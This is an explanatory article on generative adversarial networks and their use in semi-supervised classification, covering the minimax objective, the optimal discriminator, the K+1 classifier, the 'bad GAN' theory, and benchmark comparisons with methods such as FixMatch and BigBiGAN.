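# Adversarial networks that learn with few labels, and why their behaviour is hard to predict

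## What adversarial networks are and how they are trained

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial data, most often images. The other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish that artificial data from real data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design as a way to produce realistic data. Another advantage is that the contest between the networks provides a training signal without anyone labelling examples by hand.

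Labelling training examples by hand is slow and expensive. A label is the answer a person attaches to an example, such as the house number shown in a photograph. In a conversation recorded by Conn (2017) in *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, Ian Goodfellow, the first author of the 2014 paper, described a system he had worked on at Google that read street numbers in photographs so that Google Maps could place buildings. It trained on more than 10 million labelled images. Goodfellow called this very inefficient, since children learn to read numbers from a few examples in kindergarten.

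Even with that many labels, the network did not quite match human performance. Goodfellow said in the interview that the system ended up reading at human-level accuracy, but the technical paper qualifies this. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that the network read the whole number correctly on 91% of Google's internal images, compared with about 98% for human operators. It reached 98% only when the researchers discarded its low-confidence readings, which left 89% of the images. They suggested paying people to read the rest.

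The street-number reader was trained by supervised learning, in which every training example has a label and the network learns to reproduce the labels. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in examples without labels. Richard Mallah, who took part in the same interview, said this is appealing because most of the world carries no annotations, and household objects don't have sticky notes saying what they are. Semi-supervised learning sits in between, using a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It is worth trying because, as Goodfellow (2017) explains in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, a written version of a conference lecture, unlabelled examples are usually easier to get, and training on many of them can improve how a network handles new cases.

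A GAN counts as unsupervised, although its discriminator trains by ordinary supervised learning. The discriminator's only labels are "real" and "artificial", which the training program can assign automatically according to whether each example came from the dataset or the generator. A GAN still needs a collection of real examples, and its labels don't identify what an example shows, such as a dog in a photograph. The 2014 paper suggested, as future work, that what a discriminator learns about images might help a classifier (a network that assigns examples to categories) when labels are scarce.

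### The objective and the training loop

The generator, written G, takes a list of random numbers z and returns an artificial example G(z). The discriminator, written D, takes an example x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two to counterfeiters and police. Both networks act on a single quantity, V, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers:

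min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, taken over real examples in the first term and over random inputs to the generator in the second. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so V can never exceed 0, and it equals 0 only if the discriminator returns 1 for every real example and 0 for every artificial one. A discriminator that guesses, returning 0.5 for every example, gives log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −log 4, or about −1.39 with natural logarithms. Mathematicians call this a minimax objective because one side minimises what the other maximises.

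Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The program draws a small batch of real examples and a batch of random inputs, and runs the inputs through the generator to get a batch of artificial examples.
2. The discriminator scores both batches.
3. For every parameter of the discriminator, the program works out which way a small change would move V and how strongly. These numbers together make up the gradient. It then shifts all the discriminator's parameters a little in the direction that raises V.
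4. The program draws fresh random inputs, makes new artificial examples, and holds the discriminator fixed. It calculates how V would change if each pixel of each artificial image changed slightly, traces those effects back through the generator to its parameters, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers V.

The generator learns through the tracing back in the last step, which programmers call backpropagation. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview article, notes that the generator has no direct access to real images. It learns about them only through the discriminator. The 2014 paper describes this as a possible advantage, because pieces of the training images are not copied directly into the generator's parameters.

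The same step requires outputs that can change by small amounts, as a pixel's brightness can. Words cannot change this way, so there is no gradient to trace through a generator that emits them. According to Goodfellow's tutorial, a GAN trained by standard backpropagation cannot have a generator with discrete outputs.

How often to update each network is a matter of judgement. The 2014 algorithm allows several discriminator steps for every generator step, but Goodfellow and colleagues used one in their experiments, which takes the least computation. Training the discriminator to its best state in every cycle would take far too much computation, and on a finite dataset the discriminator would start to fit the peculiarities of the examples it had seen. By late 2016 Goodfellow preferred to update both networks simultaneously, one step each, while noting that many other researchers recommended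 extra steps for one of them. Many implementations also give the generator a slightly different loss (the quantity that a network's training reduces) so that its gradient is stronger early in training.

*How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) describes the discriminator as a training device that plays no part in producing new examples. Chen also compares GANs with systems that many people now use. A GAN makes a complete image from its random input in one pass. Diffusion models begin with noise and clean it up over many steps, and most text generators add one piece of a word at a time. Neither needs two competing networks for its basic training.

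### What the best discriminator computes

Suppose that the generator stays fixed and the discriminator can be any function at all. Write p_data(x) for the probability of the example x in the real data and p_gen(x) for its probability in the generator's output. The contribution of x to V is then

p_data(x) · log d + p_gen(x) · log(1 − d)

where d is the discriminator's answer for x. Since the discriminator may answer separately for every x, the way to maximise V is to maximise this expression at each x in turn. Its slope with respect to d is p_data(x)/d − p_gen(x)/(1 − d). Setting the slope to zero and solving for d gives the optimal discriminator:

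D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, explains the formula with a fair coin toss. An example is drawn from the real data if the coin lands heads and from the generator if it lands tails. D*(x) is the probability that the coin landed heads, given that the example drawn was x. No classifier with the same information can do better than D*.

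Suppose the data have two possible outcomes, A and B, which are equally common in the real data, but the generator produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The best discriminator returns 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, for A and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83, for B. An A is probably artificial, because the generator produces too many of them, and a B is probably real. The generator is trained to lower the average of log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. This quantity is −0.44 for A and −1.79 for B, so the update shifts probability from A to B, toward the real distribution.

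The generator receives more information here than a verdict of "real" or "artificial". Dividing D* by 1 − D* gives the ratio of the two probabilities. For B that ratio is 5, so B is five times as common in the real data as in the generator's output. Goodfellow says in the tutorial that one could therefore think of the discriminator as more a teacher than an adversary, though he adds that the idea had not led to much in the mathematics.

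With the optimal discriminator in place, V depends on the generator alone. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted D* into the objective and found that

V = −log 4 + 2 × (Jensen-Shannon divergence between p_data and p_gen)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are. To compute it, one mixes the two sets half and half, measures how far each original is from the mixture, and averages the two results. Each of these measurements is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability in the original and its probability in the mixture. The divergence is 0 when the two sets are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no outcome in common. A generator trained against a perfect discriminator reduces the divergence between its output and the real data, and it reaches the minimum only by reproducing the real data's probabilities exactly.

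The following values for the two-outcome case come from putting different generators into the formulas.

| Generator's probabilities for A and B | D* on A | D* on B | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The table includes the bottom row because the generator learns from the discriminator's outputs. If those outputs stayed fixed at 0.36 and 0.83, the generator would do best by producing B every time, which would leave it further from the data than when it started. The discriminator therefore has to be updated as the generator changes, and the generator has to change in small steps.

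In the row where both networks have finished, the generator matches the data and the discriminator returns 0.5 for everything. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither network can do better by changing alone. Training a GAN means looking for such a state. Goodfellow considers this the method's main drawback, because finding an equilibrium is harder than finding the lowest point of a single function. In practice the search is local. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) defines a local equilibrium as a point where neither network can lower its own loss by changing its parameters within a small neighbourhood, which does not require the generator to match the data.

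### What the theorem assumes

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the generator's probabilities converge to those of the real data. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity, so they can represent any function, and that averages are taken over the true distribution of the data, which amounts to having unlimited examples. It also assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every cycle and that the probabilities p_gen can be adjusted directly, as in the example with A and B. A real training program can only adjust the generator's parameters and accept the probabilities that result.

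None of these conditions holds in practice. A network of finite size can represent only some distributions. The proof also relies on the problem having the shape of a single valley with one bottom, and the problem loses that shape when it is written in terms of the network's parameters. The 2014 paper acknowledges this but argues that networks of this type are a reasonable choice even without guarantees, because they work well elsewhere. Goodfellow's tutorial says more bluntly that the convergence results "do not apply" to GANs as people train them.

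The data are also always finite. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) criticises the earlier theory for averaging over infinitely many samples, when real training uses small batches. According to *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a program therefore trains an "empirical discriminator", which is fitted to a particular set of real and artificial examples and only approximates D*. One can estimate how closely by comparing the discriminator's performance on its training examples with its performance on examples held back. Zhao gives the example of a finite sample drawn from a smooth bell-shaped distribution. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the sample and that distribution is log 2, the maximum, even if the sample is perfectly representative. A smooth distribution gives zero probability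 to any finite set of points, so by this measure the two do not overlap.

One update per cycle does not produce an optimal discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the discriminator stays close to its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly enough. This is plausible but not part of the proof.

It is unclear whether an equilibrium always exists. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) lists this as an open theoretical question for networks of limited size, and proves only that an approximate equilibrium exists for a special class of generators. This does not show that GANs fail, but the theorem is no reason to expect a particular training run to succeed, so whoever runs it has to check the result by other means.

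### Scoring the output

It is hard to tell from the training scores how good a generator is. If the discriminator's output stays at 0.5, the generator may be perfect, or the discriminator may be too weak to distinguish real examples from generated ones. The 2014 paper used a separate measure, an estimate of how probable held-back real examples would be under the generator, where higher is better. The GAN scored 225 on handwritten digits, compared with 214 for the best of three older methods, and 2057 on a set of faces, compared with 2110 for the best older method. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the estimate was noisy and worked badly for data with many dimensions, which includes most images.

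Two other scores are now standard for images. The Inception score is computed by running generated images through an image classifier named Inception. It is high when the classifier is confident about each image and its predictions vary widely across images. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the statistics of the same classifier's internal features for real and generated images, and lower is better. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* introduced FID and found it more consistent than the Inception score, which does not use the real images. Both scores depend on a classifier trained on labelled photographs, so evaluation relies on human labels even when training used none.

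### Two terms with more than one meaning

"Adversarial training" has two meanings. Here it means training a generator and a discriminator against each other. In security research, it means training a classifier on inputs that somebody has altered to fool it, so that it becomes harder to fool. Goodfellow has worked on both subjects, which adds to the confusion. He told Conn about object recognisers that mistake a panda for a school bus when the image has been altered but still looks much the same to a person, and about oddly coloured glasses that defeat face recognition. Those attacks target classifiers that have already been trained, and they do not require a generator.

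"Unpredictable" causes more trouble, since people say it of GANs and of the systems that descend from them with three different things in mind.

The same code, started from different random parameters, can produce a good generator in one run and a useless one in another. The 2014 paper partly explains this by noting that a generator built from a neural network has many critical points, where the gradient is zero. Training can settle at one of these points, though some runs never settle.

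The training scores also do not show whether the system works. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* argues that training can appear successful while the generator's distribution is still far from the real one by standard measures. This can happen even if every run gives the same result, so a developer can predict the scores exactly without knowing whether the generator is any good.

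People also call a system unpredictable when the finished product does things its makers did not foresee. Goodfellow said in the interview that developers have little theory for predicting exactly what a deep neural network will learn from a given training set. Stable training does not remove this problem, and neither do accurate scores, because a score covers only what somebody thought to measure. This meaning of "unpredictable" is also the least specific to GANs, since Goodfellow was talking about deep networks in general.

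## Training a classifier with a handful of labels

Two papers from 2016 combined the discriminator and the classifier into a single network, following the 2014 paper's suggestion that a discriminator might help a classifier when labels are scarce. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) tested the method at length. Odena (2016) proposed it independently in a short workshop paper, *Semi-Supervised Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks*, and acknowledged that the other group's experiments were much more thorough.

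An ordinary discriminator classifies images as "real" or "generated". The combined network sorts them into K + 1 classes, where K is the number of real categories. For handwritten digits K is ten, and the eleventh class is for the generator's output. For a labelled digit, training pushes the network toward the correct class. For an unlabelled digit, the correct class is unknown but must be one of the first ten, so training pushes the network away from the eleventh. For a generated image, training pushes it toward the eleventh.

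Odena hoped for a feedback loop. An image that doesn't clearly fit any category is more likely to be generated, so a network that classifies well should also be good at spotting generated images. A better discriminator should in turn train a better generator.

### What an unlabelled image contributes

The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written l. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each by the total:

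p(class j) = exp(l_j) / (exp(l_1) + … + exp(l_K) + exp(l_K+1))

Adding the same number to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so one logit is redundant. Salimans and colleagues therefore fixed the logit of the generated class at 0, which makes its exponential 1. If Z stands for the sum of the exponentials of the K real classes, the probability that an image is real becomes

D(x) = Z / (Z + 1)

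and the probability of class j, given that the image is real, is exp(l_j) / Z. The network then has K outputs, like any other classifier, and Z does the discriminator's work.

Training reduces the sum of two losses:

L_supervised = −E[log(exp(l_y) / Z)]

L_unsupervised = −E[log D(x)] − E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first is an average over labelled images, where l_y is the logit of the correct class. The second has one average over real images, for which the program ignores any labels, and one over generated images. It is V from the original GAN game with the sign reversed.

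Suppose there are three real classes and the network gives an image the logits 2, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, so their sum, Z, is 8.76. The probability that the image is real is 8.76 / 9.76, or 0.90. If it is real, the probability of the first class is 7.39 / 8.76, or 0.84.

If the image is labelled as the first class, the supervised loss is −log 0.84, or 0.17. If it is labelled as the third class, the loss is 3.17, so training makes a much larger correction. If the image has no label, the only loss is −log 0.90, or 0.11. Gradient descent on this unlabelled loss raises each logit in proportion to (1 − D) × p(class j if real). For a generated image, it lowers each logit in proportion to D × p(class j if real).

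| Class | Logit | Probability if real | Push if the image is real but unlabelled | Push if the image is generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.84 | +0.086 | −0.76 |
| Second | 0 | 0.11 | +0.012 | −0.10 |
| Third | −1 | 0.04 | +0.004 | −0.04 |

An unlabelled image carries only the information that it belongs to one of the classes. Training on it nevertheless mostly raises the score of the class that the network already ranks highest, which reinforces the current prediction whether or not it is right. Because the network uses the same parameters for all images, each update also changes how it classifies other images.

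The generator has to be reasonably good because of the factor (1 − D). If it produced only noise, the network would soon be certain that every real image was real. With D at 0.999, an unlabelled image would push the network about a hundred times less than in the table. Salimans and colleagues say more generally that the unsupervised loss helps only if the classifier cannot minimise it trivially, so the generator has to approximate the data.

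### Feature matching and the results of 2016

Salimans and colleagues did not train their generator to fool the discriminator directly. They used feature matching, which gives the generator a different target. Write f(x) for the activations of an intermediate layer of the discriminator, a list of numbers that describe the image x. The generator reduces

‖E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]‖²

The feature matching loss is the squared distance between the average features of real images and those of generated ones. The discriminator trains as usual, so these are the features that currently help it distinguish real images from generated ones. Salimans and colleagues used this loss to keep the generator from overtraining on the current discriminator. A generator that reproduced the data exactly would reduce the distance to zero, but they had no guarantee that training would produce one.

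Matching an average is a weak requirement. Suppose a feature equals 0 for half of the real images and 1 for the other half. A generator matches the average if the feature equals 0.5 for every image it produces, even though no real image has that value.

The experiments used three standard collections of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers cut from street photographs, and CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures in ten categories such as airplane, cat and truck. The researchers kept a few labels, discarded the rest, and repeated each experiment with different random selections of labelled images. The number after ± is the spread across those repetitions.

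| Dataset | Labels kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 1,677 ± 452 of 10,000 images |
| MNIST | 50 | 221 ± 136 of 10,000 |
| MNIST | 100 | 93 ± 6.5 of 10,000 |
| MNIST | 200 | 90 ± 4.2 of 10,000 |
| SVHN | 500 | 18.44 ± 4.8% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.11 ± 1.3% |
| SVHN | 2,000 | 6.16 ± 0.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 21.83 ± 2.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.63 ± 2.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 17.72 ± 1.82% |

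With ten labelled examples of each digit, the network misclassified fewer than 1% of the test images, but with two of each it misclassified about 17%, and the results varied widely between runs. This may be partly because unlabelled images tend to reinforce the network's existing guesses, many of which are wrong when it has only two labelled examples of each digit, but the paper does not test this.

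These were the best published results of their time, but by very different margins. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the error was half the 16.61% of the best earlier method in the comparison. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 18.63%, about one point below the 19.58% of the best earlier method in the comparison, CatGAN, which also trains a generator against a classifier with several classes. That improvement is smaller than the spread in the new method's own results. Combining the predictions of ten separately trained networks cut the CIFAR-10 error to 15.59%, so different runs were making different mistakes.

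Odena tested the generator's contribution more cleanly, by comparing the full system with an identical one whose generator was never updated. On MNIST, training the generator raised accuracy from 0.750 to 0.802 with 25 labels and from 0.895 to 0.928 with 100, but gave no gain with 1,000 (0.964 against 0.965). These are the best results from a search over learning rates, and Odena reports no spread. An accuracy of 0.928 means about 720 errors in 10,000, while Salimans and colleagues had 93 with the same number of labels, so the details of the implementation mattered more than the presence of a generator.

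### Why worse images gave a better classifier

Salimans and colleagues found that the technique that generated more realistic digits trained a worse classifier. People could easily tell the digits produced by feature matching from real ones. With minibatch discrimination, which lets the discriminator compare the images in a batch with one another, paid judges could identify the artificial digits only 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet the paper says in one place that minibatch discrimination "does not work at all" for semi-supervised learning, and in another only that it gives a worse classifier than feature matching. Salimans and colleagues wrote that they did not yet fully understand how the generator and the classifier interact.

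Labels made the generated images look better to people. Salimans and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator learning to attend to the features people use to recognise objects. Odena also got clearer digits with labels than without.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, proposed an explanation in two parts. They first considered a perfect generator, whose images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The best estimate of the probability that an image is real is then 0.5 for every image, and the network can output 0.5 without improving its classification. In the example with logits 2, 0 and −1, subtracting 2.17 from all three gives −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. Z is now 1 and D is 0.5, but the probability of the first class is still 0.84. The same kind of adjustment works for every image, including those that the network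 misclassifies. A classifier with unlimited capacity can therefore minimise the unsupervised loss and still make every mistake it would have made with the labelled images alone.

This result is narrower than the paper's title. It shows that a perfect generator does not guarantee improvement, but not that it does harm. A real network also has limited capacity, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that its particular training path decides how well it generalises.

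The second part concerns a generator that produces only what the real data lack. Dai and colleagues call it a complement generator. Picture each image as a point in feature space, the space of the numbers that the network's last layer receives. Cats occupy one region and dogs another, and the generator fills the gap between them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The network learns to reject the generated points, so in the gap every class has a logit of zero or less.
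2. Suppose that the network mistakes an unlabelled cat for a dog. It recognises the image as real, so its dog logit is positive there.
3. The dog logit is also positive at some labelled dog, which the network classifies correctly.
4. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. Along a straight line between the two points, the dog logit therefore changes at a constant rate, and it stays positive the whole way.
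5. That line has to cross the gap, where the dog logit cannot be positive. The supposed mistake is impossible.

The boundary between cats and dogs must therefore lie in the gap, where it should be. The proof requires unlimited generated samples, at least one labelled example in each region, and a network that handles all its training data correctly. It also assumes that cats and dogs occupy separate regions of a feature space that the network has to learn. Dai and colleagues point out that this holds if one counts only the densest part of each class, but the guarantee then covers only those parts.

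On this account, feature matching works because it imitates the data imperfectly. Many of the images it produces are close to real ones but don't match them. In two-dimensional experiments, where the researchers could plot every point, most of the generated features did fall between the classes.

### How much the theory explains

Dai and colleagues then built a generator to exploit the idea. They kept feature matching and added two terms, one that rewards variety and another that penalises images to which a separately trained network assigns a high probability. On some datasets they also trained the classifier to make more confident predictions on unlabelled images. The best versions beat all three 2016 figures, with 79.5 ± 9.8 errors on MNIST using 100 labels, and error rates of 4.25 ± 0.03% on SVHN using 1,000 labels and 14.41 ± 0.30% on CIFAR-10 using 4,000.

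The effects of the individual terms support the theory less well than the combined results do. The penalty on probable images is the term that most directly makes the generator "bad". On MNIST it reduced the number of errors from 85.0 to 79.5, with a spread of about ten on each figure. On SVHN it changed the error from 4.25% to 4.19%, which the researchers called negligible. They did not try it on CIFAR-10. They explained that the generated MNIST digits were realistic enough to need the penalty, while the generated house numbers were not. Most of the improvement on the harder datasets came from the variety term. On CIFAR-10 that term alone lowered the error from 16.14% to 14.41%. This is compatible with the theory, because a varied generator covers more of the gaps, but variety could help for other reasons.

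The 16.14% error comes from Dai and colleagues' implementation of plain feature matching, which added noise to the discriminator's input and used a different form of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). The same method had an error of 18.63% a year earlier. More than half of the total improvement on CIFAR-10 therefore did not depend on the new terms.

In *Semi-Supervised Learning with GANs*, Lecouat, Foo and colleagues (2018) used the architecture of Salimans and colleagues but reduced the batch size from 100 to 25 for CIFAR-10, trained somewhat longer and initialised the discriminator's parameters differently. The CIFAR-10 error dropped from 18.63 ± 2.32% to 15.5 ± 0.35%, and the SVHN error from 8.11% to 5.6%. Lecouat and colleagues called this surprising and took it as a sign of how sensitive GAN training is to its settings.

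Their new idea reduced the CIFAR-10 error by one more point, to 14.45%. It penalises the classifier for changing its answer when the generator's random input changes slightly, because such a change should yield a similar image of the same thing. This requires a generator that imitates the data well, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues recommend, yet the two methods performed equally well. A good generator may still be useful as a source of realistic variations, even if it adds nothing through the extra class.

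Triple-GAN, another method from 2017, avoids the conflict by separating the two jobs. In the K + 1 design, the network should classify a perfect generated cat as both generated and a cat. Triple-GAN has a classifier that assigns labels to real images, a generator that makes an image for a given label, and a discriminator that judges whether an image and its label came from the labelled data. *Semi-supervised learning based on generative adversarial network* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared Triple-GAN with the bad GAN, using the same generator and classifier architectures for both.

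Triple-GAN was more accurate than the bad GAN when labels were very scarce. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, its accuracy was 81.08%, against 77.58% for the bad GAN. With 4,000 labels the two were nearly level, at 82.82% and 82.89%. On MNIST with 20 labels, Triple-GAN reached 95.93%, against 68.12%, but only after the researchers had chosen representative examples by hand. With randomly chosen examples it reached 76.78 ± 6.47%. In one failed run, the labelled 4s looked like 9s, and the generator produced many 9s when given the label 4. Somebody with only 20 labels may not be able to tell easily whether the labelled examples are representative.

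Li and colleagues also tested the bad GAN independently. Their version had an error of 17.1% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, compared with the 14.41% that Dai and colleagues published. They found both methods sensitive to batch size. *Semi-supervised Learning using Adversarial Training with Good and Bad Samples*, also from 2019, combined the two approaches and reported further gains. It used realistic image-label pairs as extra training data and unrealistic images to position the boundaries.

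### Methods without a generator

Other researchers were meanwhile getting similar results with simpler methods that do not need a second, competing network. Consistency methods train a network to give the same output for an image and a slightly altered copy, which requires no label. Pseudo-labelling treats the network's own confident predictions as labels.

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) compared several of these methods under equal conditions. Its authors include Odena and Goodfellow, one from each of the two 2016 papers on the K + 1 classifier. Every method, as well as a baseline trained only on the labelled images, used the same network and got 1,000 trials to find good settings. They did not test a GAN because the comparison covered only methods that add a term to the loss and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

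On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the baseline had an error of 20.26%, and pseudo-labelling reduced it to 17.78%. The lowest error, 13.13%, came from combining a term that encourages confident predictions with virtual adversarial training, which looks for the tiny change to an image that would most alter the network's output and trains the network to resist it. Despite its name, this method has no generator. The gains were smaller than earlier papers had claimed, because much of the published advantage had come from weak baselines. For one consistency method, the original paper had reported a drop in error from 34.85% to 12.36%, while Oliver and colleagues found a drop from 20.26% to 16.37%.

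Oliver and colleagues also point out that the usual SVHN experiment trains on 1,000 labels but uses about 7,000 more labelled images to choose its settings. Someone with only 1,000 labels could not do that, and methods as sensitive to settings as these GANs could then perform much worse. They also found that semi-supervised methods can get much worse when the unlabelled images include things outside the categories of interest. Their example is recognising ten particular people with the help of a large collection of strangers' faces. The K + 1 loss makes no allowance for such images, since it pushes every unlabelled real image toward one of the K classes.

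*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined consistency with pseudo-labels and achieved much higher accuracy. It shows the network a lightly altered version of an unlabelled image, perhaps flipped or shifted. If the network gives some class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the image's label, and FixMatch trains the network to predict it for a heavily distorted version of the same image. If no class reaches 0.95, FixMatch ignores the image until one does. It would ignore the example with logits 2, 0 and −1, where the leading class has a probability of 0.84. The K + 1 classifier, by contrast, learns from every unlabelled image, including those it gets wrong.

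The following table gives CIFAR-10 errors with 4,000 labels.

| Method | Trains a generator | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| K + 1 classifier with feature matching | yes | 18.63 ± 2.32% | Salimans and colleagues |
| The same, retuned | yes | 15.5 ± 0.35% | Lecouat and colleagues |
| Bad GAN | yes | 14.41 ± 0.30% | Dai and colleagues |
| Labelled images only | no | 20.26 ± 0.38% | Oliver and colleagues |
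| Virtual adversarial training with confident predictions | no | 13.13 ± 0.39% | Oliver and colleagues |
| FixMatch | no | 4.26 ± 0.05% | Sohn and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the networks differ and the GAN experiments did not use data augmentation (training on altered copies of images), which FixMatch depends on. But FixMatch's lead is too large to ignore. Its error was about 5% with 250 labels, and between 11% and 14% with 40 labels (four per class), depending on the type of distortion. Even with 40 labels, it did slightly better than the bad GAN did with 4,000. FixMatch also used the same settings for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and for every number of labels, which is useful when there are too few labels for tuning. Its results were still erratic with very few labels, and its error with 40 had a spread of more than three percentage points.

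The success of heavy distortion is at least consistent with the bad GAN argument. Sohn and colleagues remark that the distorted images almost certainly lie outside the data distribution, and that earlier work had found this beneficial. However, the K + 1 classifier learns to keep such images out of every real class, whereas FixMatch learns to keep them in the class of the original. A few lines of image-processing code can produce the distortions, so there is no second network to keep in balance.

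### Where adversarial classifiers survive

The GAN figures above are dated, and FixMatch is now a common baseline. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) uses it as a representative of recent methods. *SemAlign* (2026) deals with classifiers that must also work on kinds of images absent from their training. It builds on FixMatch because FixMatch had outperformed other semi-supervised methods in that setting.

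Some researchers still work on the K + 1 classifier, mainly on making it more stable. In *Population-Based Multi-Objective Training of Discriminators for Semi-Supervised GANs*, Sedeño, Chicano and Toutouh (2026) trained the plain version 30 times on MNIST with 100 labels per digit. Median accuracy was 0.75, and runs ranged from 0.52 to 0.90. Their method trains several generators and discriminators at once, with every discriminator playing against every generator. Each discriminator is scored separately on classification and on spotting generated images, instead of on the sum of the two losses, and the best networks carry over unchanged to the next round. With five generators and five discriminators, the median rose to 0.90 and the worst run to 0.83.

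That is a real gain in reliability, but from a low starting point. The experiment used 1,000 labels, and with that many Odena's network had reached an accuracy of 0.965 in 2016 with its generator switched off. The architectures differ, and Sedeño and colleagues do not report what theirs would achieve with the labelled images alone, so it is unclear whether the generator helped. Their training curves do fit the bad GAN argument. In the versions with several networks, accuracy peaked after 10 to 20 passes through the data, then declined while the generated digits improved. Sedeño and colleagues, citing Dai and colleagues, suggest that more realistic digits made the discriminator's task harder.

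Hu, Zeng and Tian (2025), in *Applications and Effect Evaluation of Generative Adversarial Networks in Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested a three-network design on MNIST and SVHN with between 10% and 50% of the labels. At 10%, an ordinary semi-supervised GAN had an accuracy of 0.764, a semi-supervised network without a generator had 0.852, and their model had 0.914. These results are weak evidence for adversarial training. Ten percent of MNIST is 6,000 labels, the paper gives one set of figures without saying which dataset they describe, and the comparison leaves out FixMatch. The ordinary GAN was also less accurate than the network without a generator at every proportion of labels.

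The method has also spread to data other than small photographs. *Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) presents it as a way to classify sounds from a few labelled examples, by keeping the discriminator's features and discarding the generator once training ends. In image segmentation, where a network assigns a category to every pixel and labelling is especially laborious, the first adversarial approach added "fake" to the categories a pixel could be assigned. *Accuracy Improvement of Semi-Supervised Segmentation Using Supervised ClassMix and Sup-Unsup Feature Discriminator* (2026) instead trains a discriminator to tell whether the segmentation network's features come from a labelled or an unlabelled photograph, and aims to make the segmentation network treat both kinds alike.

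## Other ways adversarial networks reduce the need for labels

The K + 1 classifier mixes labelled, unlabelled and generated images in one training run. Other methods use labels more separately from the adversarial training. A researcher can train a GAN without labels and reuse what it has learned, or guess the missing labels first and train the GAN on the guesses. Labels can also come from a different collection of images.

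### Reusing features learned without labels

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) tested whether what a discriminator learns without labels helps with classification. They first worked out design rules for GANs built from convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. They called these GANs DCGANs and found that the rules kept training stable in most settings.

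"Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks" describes a DCGAN trained without labels on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its discriminator then processed CIFAR-10 images, and the activations of its convolutional layers were joined into a list of 28,672 numbers for each image. A linear classifier learned to predict the category from these lists, and only this last step used labels. With 4,000 labels, the classifier reached 73.8% accuracy. Exemplar CNN, an older method that learns to recognise heavily altered copies of an image and has no generator, reached 77.4%.

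The same procedure did better on the SVHN house numbers. With 1,000 labels it had a test error of 22.48%, the best published result at the time. A network with the same architecture, trained only on the labelled images, had an error of 28.87% on validation images even after 64 trials of different settings. But Radford and colleagues used 10,000 more labelled images to choose their settings, so the objection that Oliver and colleagues raised about SVHN experiments applies here too. A year later the K + 1 classifier cut the 22.48% error by more than half with the same number of training labels.

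Donahue and Simonyan (2019), in *Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning*, took the features from a third network instead. Their system, BigBiGAN, adds an encoder E to a large GAN. The encoder does the generator's job in reverse, turning an image into a list of numbers like the generator's random input. The discriminator judges pairs:

- a real image with its code, (x, E(x))
- a generated image with the input that produced it, (G(z), z)

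The encoder and the generator both train to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable. In a generated pair the numbers determine the picture, so the discriminator could easily identify the encoder's pairs if their codes were unrelated to their images. In theory, if neither network adds randomness, the two are exact inverses at the optimum. In practice, encoding a photograph of a dog and feeding the code back to the generator often gave a different dog in a similar pose. The encoder had kept the content but lost much of the detail, which suits classification.

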